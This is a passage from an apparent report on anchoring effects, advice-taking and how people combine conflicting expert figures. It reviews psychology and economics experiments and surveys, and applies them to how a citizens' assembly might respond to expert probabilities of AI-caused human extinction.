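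Plous's chapter describes the influence as strong but reports only its direction. Medical experiments give a better idea of how far an irrelevant number can move a probability estimate. In one, 99 patients with HIV estimated the chance that a sexual partner would become infected after a condom failed. They put it at 43% after being given a low number and 64% after a high one. In another, 191 physicians in Iowa estimated the chance that hypothetical patients had a blood clot in the lung. They put it at 23% after a low number and 53% after a high one. Medical training evidently did not prevent the effect.

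Plous also warned about numbers that writers include without meaning to suggest an estimate. Pollsters in a 1984 national survey asked Americans whether they would support a missile defence that could shoot down 90% of Soviet missiles and bombers. The question may have led people to think that such defences would be about 90% effective. A newspaper columnist arguing against the defences wrote that even a 99% effective one might not be good enough, and so gave readers 99% as a starting point. In the same way, a witness who tells an assembly that "even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable" could lower the estimates of the people she is trying to alarm.

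### Replications and meta-analyses

Anchoring has held up better than many other findings in psychology. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*) retested thirteen published effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. For anchoring, they used four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, but told participants whether the answer was above or below a number, instead of asking them, before requesting an estimate.

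| Quantity | Low group learned | High group learned | Mean estimate, low group | Mean estimate, high group | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | More than 100 | Fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | More than 200,000 | Fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest | More than 2,000 feet | Less than 45,500 feet | 11,800 feet | 34,500 feet | 0.52 |
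| San Francisco to New York | More than 1,500 miles | Less than 6,000 miles | 2,850 miles | 3,990 miles | 0.25 |

The index here uses means instead of medians. On three of the four questions, the gap between the groups' estimates was between 40% and just over 50% of the gap between the numbers they had seen. Ten of the thirteen effects replicated consistently, including anchoring, which, unusually, was much larger than in the original experiment. The thirteen effects differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between participants in the United States and elsewhere.

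Some of this movement was reasonable, because every statement was true and gave participants a little information. They may also have taken "more than 2,000 feet" as a hint that the mountain was not much higher than that. Many Labs shows beyond reasonable doubt that numbers like these change estimates, but it doesn't separate sensible use of a hint from bias.

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results from the literature, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. If the answers in each group followed a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than one from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

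Such averages can be too high because journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that correcting for this bias reduced the effect only slightly. The published version calls the bias "extensive" but still finds a large effect after correcting for it. Many Labs is reassuring because its researchers planned from the start to combine all the samples, so weak or null results could not be left out.

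The variety of experiments is a bigger problem when applying the average. Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of the variation in results to real differences between experiments and the rest to chance. One such difference is whether an experiment includes a group that sees no anchor. According to Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal decisions, such as the length of a prison term, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in experiments with such a group and 0.91 in those without. Comparing a high number with a low one combines the effects of both, so quoting one figure instead of none probably has a smaller effect than the usual headline result.

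### Numbers that have little or no influence

Schley and Weingarten found that the anchoring effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchors were random numbers. This is surprising, since the experiment that made anchoring famous used a wheel of fortune to produce its numbers. In most experiments, however, participants read a question such as "Is it more or less than 90%?" without being told where the 90% came from. The conversational account would explain why such numbers have more influence than random ones. If it is right, the average effect of 0.825 overstates how far people follow numbers they know to be meaningless, but may be a better guide to how they respond to a number in an official briefing.

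The effect was also weaker or absent when the anchor measured a different quantity from the one people were estimating. Other numbers in a briefing on AI, such as the cost of data centres or the number of chatbot users, should therefore influence estimates of extinction risk much less than another probability would.

Some psychologists went further and claimed that a number can influence people even if it just appears nearby and they never compare it with anything. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported such effects in 2008. Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated one of the 2008 experiments in *Many Labs 2* (2018), and the groups barely differed (by 0.04 standard deviations). *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) discusses this failure and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion after combining the published studies and running new ones. Organisers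 therefore don't need to worry about incidental numbers, such as page numbers or the "6.2" in a model's name.

Early experiments on willingness to pay found strong anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies in which 21,997 people chose how much to pay for something. Anchors influenced both real and hypothetical payments. Several changes that were expected to strengthen the effect did not, including using precise numbers instead of round ones. A witness who says "0.38%" may therefore gain no extra influence from the decimals.

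The same studies found that the distance between two anchors matters less than how many people's answers lie between them. This could be important for AI extinction, because many estimates are close to zero. In the earlier example of ten people who answered 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, six answers lie between 0.4% and 7%, but only one lies between 45% and 90%, although the second gap is almost seven times as wide. If anchors affect probability estimates as they affect payments, replacing a quoted 7% with 0.4% would change more people's answers than replacing 90% with 45%. Low anchors also influenced payments more than high ones did. However, probabilities have an upper limit and payments don't, so these findings are only suggestive for probabilities.

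### Knowledge, incentives and warnings

Very extreme numbers influence people's estimates even when people recognise them as absurd. George Quattrone and colleagues asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Anchors like these shifted estimates as much as more plausible ones did. The researchers concluded that the effect grows as the anchor moves away from what people would have said, and then levels off. A citizen may therefore dismiss a 99% chance of extinction as ridiculous and still give a higher estimate than she would have without it.

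Anchoring also affects experts. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents spend twenty minutes looking round a house in Tucson, Arizona, that professional valuers had appraised at $135,000. The agents received ten-page information packets that were identical except for the listing price. They appraised the house at $114,204 on average when the listing price was $119,900, and at $128,754 when it was $149,900. This is an anchoring index of 0.49, similar to the indices in Many Labs, but most of the difference came from the lowest price, since the average appraisal was already $126,772 at a listing price of $129,900. The agents considered every listing price too high, but their appraisals still moved towards it. Only about one in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations, so asking assembly members whether a quoted figure influenced them would probably reveal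 little.

*50 Years of Anchoring*, however, found weaker effects among people who knew more, both in the published literature and in a new experiment with 1,968 participants. This seems to contradict the results for estate agents and physicians, as well as Chapman and Johnson's finding that more information can mean more anchoring. One possible explanation is that knowing the answer protects people more than knowing the subject. Someone who remembers that Mount Everest is about 29,000 feet high can ignore a misleading number. An estate agent knows a lot about houses but not what a particular house is worth, and an AI researcher is in a similar position when asked for the probability of extinction. Learning about AI may therefore not protect assembly members much if nothing they learn establishes that probability.

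The evidence on incentives also conflicts. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in experiments that paid people for accuracy, but those experiments may also differ from the others in their questions or participants. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested possible causes more directly in a single experiment, the one with 1,968 people, and found that payment made no detectable difference. That experiment is the better evidence because the comparison was part of its design. In the same experiment, people who had to keep something else in mind were more influenced by the anchor. Assembly members who answer a questionnaire while trying to follow a complicated session may be in a similar position.

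Warnings have a mixed record. Mussweiler and colleagues report that people usually remain influenced by an anchor even when they try to resist it. But interventions designed to reduce anchoring did reduce it, both in earlier studies and in the new experiment. Telling members to beware of a number is therefore probably less useful than giving them a specific way to counter it.

Organisers also can't identify in advance which members are most susceptible to anchoring. *Measurements of susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most measures of personal susceptibility were too unreliable to use. That may be why studies linking susceptibility to intelligence or personality have contradicted one another.

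### Scales, units and comparison risks

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that the options on a questionnaire can change people's answers. They asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while the other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Many Labs, and the effect was another of the ten that replicated.

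The response options changed people's reports even of their own television viewing. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found the same effect in expert judgments of risk in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000). They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Some clinicians answered on a scale with many options for small probabilities, and others on a scale with few. Those with more small options gave lower probabilities for the same patients. The difference remained when clinicians were taught how to make such judgments, and when they were asked for frequencies ("10 out of 100") instead of probabilities ("10%").

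On average, clinicians gave lower estimates when the scale used frequencies. But they regarded a patient with a "10 out of 100" chance of harming someone as more dangerous than a patient with a "10%" chance. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor suggested that frequencies bring frightening images to mind, since ten patients out of a hundred are ten people who hurt somebody. An organiser who switches from percentages to frequencies could therefore lower the average estimate while increasing alarm, and a questionnaire that collected only numbers would not detect the increase in alarm.

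Research on medical risk has found a related problem with the "1 in X" format. Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people see a "1 in 12" chance as larger and more worrying than an equal chance written as "10 in 120". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues then ran five replications, three of which found no significant difference. When they combined their results with the earlier ones, covering 1,131 people, the effect was real but smaller than it had first seemed, at 0.42 standard deviations. By this evidence, "1 in 250" would sound somewhat more alarming than "4 in 1,000". These studies measured how people react to a probability they have read, not what they write when they fill in the X themselves. That task is different because a larger number means a smaller risk.

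Scales can act as anchors even without an expert, partly because people may assume that whoever designed the scale knew the usual range of answers, so a typical answer is near the middle. Someone with only a rough sense of the risk may also choose a position first and then read off the number. For example, a citizen who feels that AI extinction is unlikely, but not as unlikely as it could be, might pick the second-lowest of five options. Her answer would be a probability of at most 1% on the first scale below, but at least 20% on the second.

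| Position | Scale with small options | Scale with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Below 0.1% | Below 20% |
| Second | 0.1–1% | 20–40% |
| Middle | 1–5% | 40–60% |
| Fourth | 5–20% | 60–80% |
| Highest | Above 20% | Above 80% |

A response scale can also distort answers without changing what people think. If a slider moves in whole percentage points, someone who believes the risk is 0.4% must choose between 0%, which denies the risk, and 1%, which more than doubles their estimate.

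A list of comparison risks works in much the same way. Organisers may include one because few people have a feel for probabilities below 1%, and "about as likely as dying from a lightning strike" gives them something to compare with. But the list also affects which numbers a citizen considers for AI extinction. She considers probabilities of one in many thousands or millions if most of the comparisons are rare accidents, and percentages if they are common illnesses. The public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament used a list ranging from a coin toss to events with a chance of one in many millions.

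Such a list may have the opposite effect on verbal ratings. Marsh and Parducci asked people to rate the morality of 27 kinds of behaviour, mixed with 29 others. When the others were mostly immoral, people rated the 27 as more moral because they looked better by comparison. Similarly, a list of tiny risks might lead a citizen to write a smaller number for AI extinction and yet call the risk "very high", because that number is still much larger than any other on the list. Organisers could detect this by asking for both a number and a verbal rating.

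### What short, solitary tasks leave open

Most of these experiments take only a few minutes, with participants giving an estimate almost immediately after considering a number. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, twenty people and four pairs of questions are enough to demonstrate anchoring. In an assembly, days or weeks may pass between the briefing and the vote, and members will see dozens of other numbers in between. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* found that anchoring did not differ significantly with the length of the delay or how deeply participants processed the information. This agrees with Mussweiler's finding that the effect can last a week, but other results on delay conflict with it. None of the participants in these studies spent the delay studying the subject.

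Participants also answered alone, so nobody challenged the number or gave reasons for a different one, as other members of an assembly could. Discussion might weaken an anchor if someone points out that it is arbitrary, or strengthen it if members who have all read the same figure reinforce one another's estimates.

The biggest difference from a real briefing is that most of these numbers had no source. Plous, for example, did not attribute the 90% chance of nuclear war to anyone. An expert figure comes with a name, a reputation and usually an argument, all of which can change how people respond. Many Labs tested the effect of attribution, though not with numbers. People agreed more with a sentence praising "a little rebellion" when they thought George Washington had written it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had. Because most anchoring experiments name no source, they can't show how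 much more or less a number would shift a citizen's judgment if it came from a named AI researcher.

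## Experiments in which people receive conflicting expert figures

Psychologists use a task called the judge-advisor system to study how people respond to numbers attributed to a source. A participant, the "judge", estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The usual measure is the weight on advice, which is how far the judge's answer moves toward the other person's estimate. The task resembles a briefing more closely than most anchoring experiments do, but nearly all judge-advisor experiments involve a single advisor, while a briefing on AI extinction would probably quote several who disagree.

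### How far people follow one adviser

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 39% of the way to the adviser's figure. At that rate, a citizen who started at 2% and heard one expert say 10% would end at about 5%.

Many researchers think people should give an adviser's estimate 50% of the weight, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either alone. By that standard, people give advice too little weight. But the standard assumes that the judge and the adviser are about equally accurate, and a citizen who has never thought about AI extinction may have little reason to give her own first guess half the weight.

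Advisers had more influence when experimenters described them in a way that suggested high quality, such as calling them experts. People gave these advisers a weight of 48%, compared with 37% for those described neutrally and 32% for those made to sound poor. The last two did not differ reliably. If this holds for AI, calling a witness "a leading researcher" would increase her influence, but calling her "a commentator from outside the field" might not reduce it much. The adviser's actual accuracy had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for how good the adviser sounded.

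People also relied more on advice when the answer was uncertain or a matter of opinion. When advisers were described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on questions such as future coffee sales or the rating of a doctor, compared with 35% on questions with a definite answer. The risk of AI extinction is an uncertain question, so the overall average of 39% may understate how far citizens would follow an expert.

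Other features of the research make the averages too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the weight people gave to high-quality advisers from 48% to 41%. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when someone's estimate moves away from the advice, so the averages leave out these negative reactions. For example, an assembly member who distrusts AI companies might well lower her estimate after hearing an alarming figure from one of their employees.

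An average weight of 39% could mean that everyone moved 39% of the way towards the expert's figure, or that 39 people in 100 adopted it and the other 61 ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies to separate these possibilities. People most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but responses varied a great deal between people and between studies. In some studies, people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

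### Advice that people know to be useless

Researchers can separate anchoring from sensible use of advice by giving people advice that contains no information and telling them so. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that did this. Participants still moved towards the advice, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of it. Schultze had reported a similar result in his dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010).

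In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same number to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor, which is close to the ideal test of an expert's 25% against a random 25%. In all four experiments, people gave the anchor less weight than the advice, but it still moved their answers. People's confidence was related to how much they relied on advice but not to how far they followed the anchor, which suggests that they did not think the anchor told them anything.

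A briefing writer therefore can't cancel a figure's influence by adding that it is unreliable. Schultze and colleagues also found that how far anchoring moved people's judgments did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, a careless guess and a careful forecast both influence readers simply by being on the page, and the careful forecast has more influence only on readers who recognise its quality.

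In Hütter and Fiedler's experiments, as in the anchoring experiments, the effect of advice depended on whether the number referred to the quantity people were judging. Whether the advice came from a human or a computer made no difference.

### Two studies of the same disease

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (1991), the economist W. Kip Viscusi and his colleagues Wesley Magat and Joel Huber reported the most informative early experiment on two sources that disagree. With support from the US Environmental Protection Agency, they recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. An interviewer explained a disease linked to pollution, and the participants then answered questions on a computer.

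In the main task, participants imagined having to move to Area A or Area B, both identical to their present home except for a lower risk of a non-fatal nerve disease. They saw the results of two scientific studies for Area A, for example 110 cases per million people in one and 240 in the other, and a single, certain risk for Area B. The computer changed the risk in Area B until the participant considered the two areas equally good. That risk, for example 180 per million, was her answer.

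Both pairs of figures for the nerve disease (110 and 240, and 150 and 200) had a midpoint of 175. Someone who gave the two studies equal weight and did not mind uncertainty would therefore answer 175, whichever study came first. Some groups learned only that there were two studies, while others also learned which was more recent.

| First study | Second study | Dates given | People | Mean answer | Chose exactly the second figure |
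|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | No | 65 | 178 | 3 |
| 200 | 150 | No | 20 | 178 | 1 |
| 110 | 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 13 |
| 240 | 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 4 |
| 150 | 200 | Yes | 97 | 182 | 12 |
| 200 | 150 | Yes | 82 | 174 | 6 |
| 110 | 240 | Yes | 94 | 197 | 23 |
| 240 | 110 | Yes | 74 | 159 | 18 |

When the figures had no dates, their order made no visible difference to answers about the narrow pair. For the wide pair, the mean answer was 191 when the high figure came second and 170 when it came first. Of the 58 people who saw 110 and then 240, 13 treated the risk in Area A as simply 240, compared with one of the 29 who saw the reverse order.

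The order of the figures hardly affected the typical participant. The median answer to the wide pair was 180 when the high figure came second and 175 when it came first, and most people in both groups stayed near the midpoint. The difference in the means comes almost entirely from the minority who chose one of the two figures outright. Without them, the means are 177 and 178. Order seems to have influenced which study this minority believed.

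The groups are small. Only 29 people saw 240 first, so one more or one fewer of them choosing the top figure would change that group's share by more than three percentage points. The gap of 21 between the two means is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could easily be 10 or 30. Only 20 people saw 200 and then 150 without dates, too few to rule out an order effect of a few cases on the narrow pair.

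The direction of the effect also does not quite fit Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts that people who answer only once after a short, simple series will lean towards the first item. These participants leaned towards the second, and Viscusi and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed the second study was newer, although the survey did not say so.

Results from the groups that did see dates support this explanation. With the wide pair, the gap between the two orders grew from 21 cases to 38, and about a quarter of each group chose exactly the more recent figure, while nobody chose the older one. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, a draft report on the same participants, Viscusi and Magat (1991) estimated that people gave a dated second study about twice the weight of the first.

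A reader who knows nothing else about two studies has some reason to prefer the later one, since it may use better methods or build on the earlier one. The order effect without dates is harder to defend, because participants had no information about which study was better.

### Whether the higher figure gets extra weight

The two undated means for the wide pair average 181, and the two dated means average 178. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 175, so people gave the higher figure a little more than half the weight even after the effects of order cancel out.

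Viscusi and colleagues attribute this to fear of the worst case. They tested the idea by giving participants the range and average of study results on a fatal lymph cancer. The average was always 130 cases per million, but the range was 125 to 155 in one version and 105 to 135 in the other. The median answer matched the average in both versions. The mean answer was also 130 when the range extended downwards, but it was higher when the range extended upwards, although the two ranges were equally wide.

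The task's results can't distinguish people's beliefs about the risk from their dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a participant thinks the risk in Area A is probably 175. She might still accept a known risk of 190 in Area B to avoid the uncertainty, and her answer would then make her seem to believe that Area A is more dangerous than she thinks it is. An assembly member asked directly for a probability would not have to choose between a higher risk and an uncertain one.

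The computer's questions may also have influenced the answers. In another part of the project, 783 people chose between places that differed in disease risk and cost of living. Viscusi and Magat found that the value these people placed on avoiding a case of nerve disease depended heavily on the first choices they saw, with medians ranging from $2.1 million to $50 million. The opening comparison between Areas A and B could have anchored answers in the same way, but this would explain the order effect only if that comparison differed between the groups.

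Viscusi's later surveys on environmental risk, in the second half of the 1990s, found a much stronger reaction than the 1991 experiment had. When sources disagreed, people gave what he called inordinate weight to the higher estimate, whether it came from government or industry. He argued that this could help explain public overreaction to well-publicised risks. In the 1991 experiment, the extra weight was modest on average, and Viscusi and Magat concluded that there was no evidence of alarmist behaviour, meaning a reaction too large for any rational learner.

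### A test with climate forecasts

In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, the economist Trudy Ann Cameron (2002) tested for alarmism with a question on which people already had views. She asked 608 students aged 17 to 23 to predict the average annual temperature where they lived for the decade 2011 to 2020. They first saw a graph of past temperatures, which had averaged 63.5°F, and marked a best guess, a high guess and a low guess on drawings of thermometers. Then they broke a seal in the booklet and found two forecasts, one attributed to "government scientists" and the other to "environmental groups". Finally, they revised their own predictions.

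The outside forecasts were invented, and Cameron varied them from student to student. The government scientists' best guess was 65.5°F or 66.5°F, and the environmental groups' was 66.5°F or 69.5°F. The two could therefore agree or differ by up to four degrees, and the environmental groups' figure was never lower than the government scientists'.

On average, the students gave about 43% of the weight to their own first guess and just under 29% to each outside source. The environmental groups' forecast was usually higher, but they gave it no extra weight. The students generally did not overreact to the two forecasts by giving them a combined weight above 100%. A few may have done so, but too few to affect the results.

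This result conflicts with Viscusi's later surveys, perhaps because people were judging different things. A forecast of 69.5°F is less frightening than a higher chance of disease. Cameron's students also had to make a first guess, which gave them an estimate they could stick to, while the shoppers in Greensboro had no earlier opinion about Area A. A question about AI extinction is frightening, like those in Viscusi's surveys, and many people will already have some opinion about it, as Cameron's students did.

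The students did not follow Bayes' rule either, at least in its textbook form. That form weights each forecast by its precision, which is one divided by its variance (a measure of how wide the forecaster's range is):

new best guess = sum of (each best guess × its precision) ÷ sum of the precisions

The government scientists' ranges were much narrower than the environmental groups'. With the average variances in the experiment, the formula gives the government scientists about 59% of the weight, the student 25% and the environmental groups 16%. The students seem to have taken the width of the ranges into account much less than the formula does. They also remained too uncertain by the textbook standard, under which three forecasts together should be more precise than any one of them. On average, the students' final ranges were wider than the government scientists' ranges.

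This is not necessarily irrational, because the formula assumes that the sources are independent and that their stated uncertainty is accurate. A student who thought the government scientists were overconfident would be right to give them less weight. Someone could also reasonably give less weight to an AI expert whose range seems suspiciously narrow.

The students' average forecast hardly changed, from 66.6°F to 66.7°F, but the spread of their individual forecasts (the standard deviation) fell by a third. An organiser who compared only the averages before and after a briefing could wrongly conclude that the quoted figures had no influence, even if they had changed people's judgments by lowering high estimates and raising low ones.

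### When experts disagree more

Disagreement between the two sources made Cameron's students rely more on their own first guesses. A rough calculation from Cameron's estimates suggests that a typical student gave that guess about a third of the weight when the sources agreed and about half when they differed by four degrees.

Viscusi's experiment implies that adding a sceptic's figure to an alarming briefing would change the judgments people reach. Cameron's implies that it would also make people less willing to revise their judgments at all. Cameron points out that interest groups could exploit this. A lobbyist who wants an assembly to keep its present opinion could supply a figure far enough from the others to make the experts look divided, even if the figure is unconvincing.

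People can return to an earlier opinion without wanting to defend it. In the computer simulations in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, noisier advice caused the simulated decision-makers to return to their prior beliefs, although nobody had programmed them to favour evidence that confirmed those beliefs. An observer could easily have mistaken this for confirmation bias.

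Viscusi also found that the tilt towards the higher estimate was greatest when experts disagreed. "Experts put the risk between 110 and 240" suggests that everyone accepts the uncertainty, while "one expert says 110 and another says 240" suggests that someone is wrong, even though both could lead a reader to the same estimate. The lymph cancer task was closer to the first wording because people saw one range with an average. Very few chose the top figure, but this could be due to either the stated average or the narrower range, which spanned only 30 cases.

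### How earlier attitudes affect the reading of a range

Viscusi found that when experts disagreed about an environmental risk, smokers gave less weight to the higher estimate than non-smokers did and were more likely to average the two. Smoking may make people more relaxed about alarming figures, or people who are already relaxed about them may be more likely to smoke. Either way, the members of an assembly that includes both smokers and non-smokers won't all respond to a pair of conflicting expert figures in the same way.

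Cameron found several such differences among her students:

- More conservative students gave less weight to both sources' high guesses.
- Students who considered themselves well informed about the environment gave less weight to both sources' best guesses.
- Women gave both sources more weight than men did, but they also returned to their own opinions more sharply when the sources disagreed.
- Students who thought the research team favoured action on climate change gave less weight to the government scientists' high guess.

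The last result shows that the students' suspicion of the researchers reduced the influence of the scientists whom the researchers quoted. In an assembly, members who think that the organisers want a particular outcome may likewise discount a figure from an expert they would otherwise trust.

These were exploratory comparisons among economics students at one place, and some changed when Cameron altered her statistical model. The gender difference in particular may not generalise, because Bailey and colleagues found no relation between the share of women in a sample and how much weight people gave advice on average. It is more plausible that political attitudes affect how people read a contested forecast, but we can't tell from these data which attitudes would matter for AI.

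### Figures that differ by a factor of 66

The figures in the wide disease pair, 110 and 240, differ by a factor of about 2.2. The safety leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and Yampolskiy's 99% is about 260 times the superforecasters' figure. Experiments in which the figures differ by a factor of about two can't directly show how people respond to gaps this large.

Even the finding that most people stay near the middle is hard to apply to extinction probabilities, because the middle depends on the scale. For 110 and 240, the ordinary average is 175 and the average on a ratio scale is about 162, so people can use either one with little effect. But the choice matters a great deal for 0.38% and 25%, as the earlier example of the two witnesses showed.

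The median answers in Greensboro, between 175 and 185 for the wide pair, suggest that people averaged the numbers rather than their ratios. If assembly members did the same, the sceptics' exact figure would barely affect their average, as with the citizen in that example when she averaged percentages.

As an illustration, we can apply the average weights from the wide disease pair to the AI figures. Members who heard 0.38% and then 25% would end at about 15.7% on average, and members who heard them in reverse order would end at about 11.8%. If the figures came with dates, the averages would be 16.9% and 9.7%. These gaps of about four and seven percentage points are large compared with the superforecasters' estimate.

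The weights themselves would probably change, though. In the undated groups, about 5% of people chose the second figure outright when the pair was narrow, compared with 14% to 22% when it was wide. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but there is a good reason to expect one. Two studies that find 150 and 200 cases could both be roughly right, but if one group of experts says 0.38% and another says 25%, a citizen may reasonably conclude that one group has misunderstood the problem and try to work out which.

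An assembly that reasoned like this would split into two camps, and its median could then be unstable. In Greensboro the median was the stable measure because most people were near the middle. But if 51 of 101 members adopt 25% and the other 50 adopt 0.38%, the median is 25%, and it drops to 0.38% if one of the 51 switches to the lower figure. The mean stays close to 13% either way, although no member believes that figure.

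Other members might ignore the figure that seems too far from their own view. In experiments that gave people two, four or eight opinions at once, participants heavily discounted those distant from their own first estimates. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found in six experiments that the weight people give advice follows a curve as distance grows, rather than declining steadily as earlier research had suggested. For AI extinction, it isn't clear what counts as distant, since a low figure can be close to someone's own estimate in percentage points but far from it as a ratio.

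The disease figures also had a firmer basis than the AI ones. A shopper who read "110 cases per million" could assume that somebody had counted cases, and that a bigger study would settle the disagreement. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, note that precise estimates of low probabilities need large samples, which is especially a problem for new risks. There are no cases of human extinction to count. Citizens who realise this might trust all the figures less and stay closer to their own first estimates. Or they might rely more on the experts, as people did in the advice experiments when the answer was uncertain.

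Dates could be especially misleading in a briefing about AI. The superforecasters' low figures are from 2022 and the safety leaders' high ones are from 2026, so a list in date order would end with the alarming figures. Readers have some reason to prefer recent estimates, since AI has changed enormously in four years, but the 2026 survey asked different people about a broader outcome than the 2022 tournament did. A reader who treated the survey as an update would mistake a difference between two groups for a change in expert opinion.

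## Surveys that changed how people were asked about AI extinction

The shoppers and students in those experiments judged diseases and temperatures. Other researchers have asked the public about AI extinction, varying the response format, the examples or the arguments given with the question. None of them set out to test expert figures, but some of these variations changed answers far more than an adviser's number did in the laboratory.

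### Two answers from the same graduates

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions and had them answer in percentages. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says he first wondered whether he had learned anything from the experts, since random people on the internet gave much the same answers.

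*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction within 100 years, from 395 Americans, who were fairly confident in their answers.

The institute then surveyed the graduates again with a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

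| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | The same as odds | Median in "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. An official weighing the cost of a safety policy would probably approve it given the first figure but not the second.

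The two sets of answers also contradict each other. In the percentage survey, the graduates' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. That is 300 times the probability they later gave for extinction by 2100, even though the longer period includes the years up to 2030.

The ratio between the risks changed much less. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI when respondents answered in percentages, and twice as high when they answered in "1 in X" form. An organiser could therefore learn something from how citizens compare two risks, even if the absolute numbers are unreliable.

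### What could have lowered the answers

For the second survey, the institute changed the units and added the examples. It also asked people a question they had already answered, which may have suggested to some that their first answer was wrong. The results can't show how much each change contributed.

The units may have influenced the answers. To write 1 in 30 million as a percentage, people have to type 0.0000033%, but in the "1 in X" format they only need to add zeros to a whole number. One reader of the results thought that people who consider AI extinction possible but very unlikely will give very different numbers in the two formats, because 0.1% feels low and "1 in 1,000" feels high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports the direction of this effect, reporting that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone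 looking for odds that feel small enough would therefore have to choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format.

But units alone seem unlikely to lower an answer 600,000-fold. The format effects in the medical experiments were modest, and the graduates' answer for 2030 shows that they could write very small percentages. So could the superforecasters, whose highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest.

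Better evidence against using the examples came when the institute repeated the exercise without the least likely events on the list. Several people gave the lowest probability that remained. Karger said they were "just choosing the lowest number we give them". These people seem to have intended to choose the bottom of whatever list they saw, so their number depended on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated or might simply be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers do reflect an opinion, but the 30 million figure means little.

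Another reader proposed an experiment to test whether the examples or the units caused the drop. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would answer in "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, from a coin toss to the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The first group would give tiny answers if the examples caused the drop, and the second would if the units did. A third group could answer in percentages twice, without examples, to show the effect of repetition alone.

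Neither format clearly reveals what people believe. In the same interview, Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that she was an optimist and leaned towards a lower risk, though not zero, maybe 15%. People who think in percentages may say 15% when they mean "unlikely", and Axios similarly says that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the "1 in X" answer looks no more considered. Taken literally, it means that AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a random baby is to become president, and few of the graduates can have compared the two carefully.

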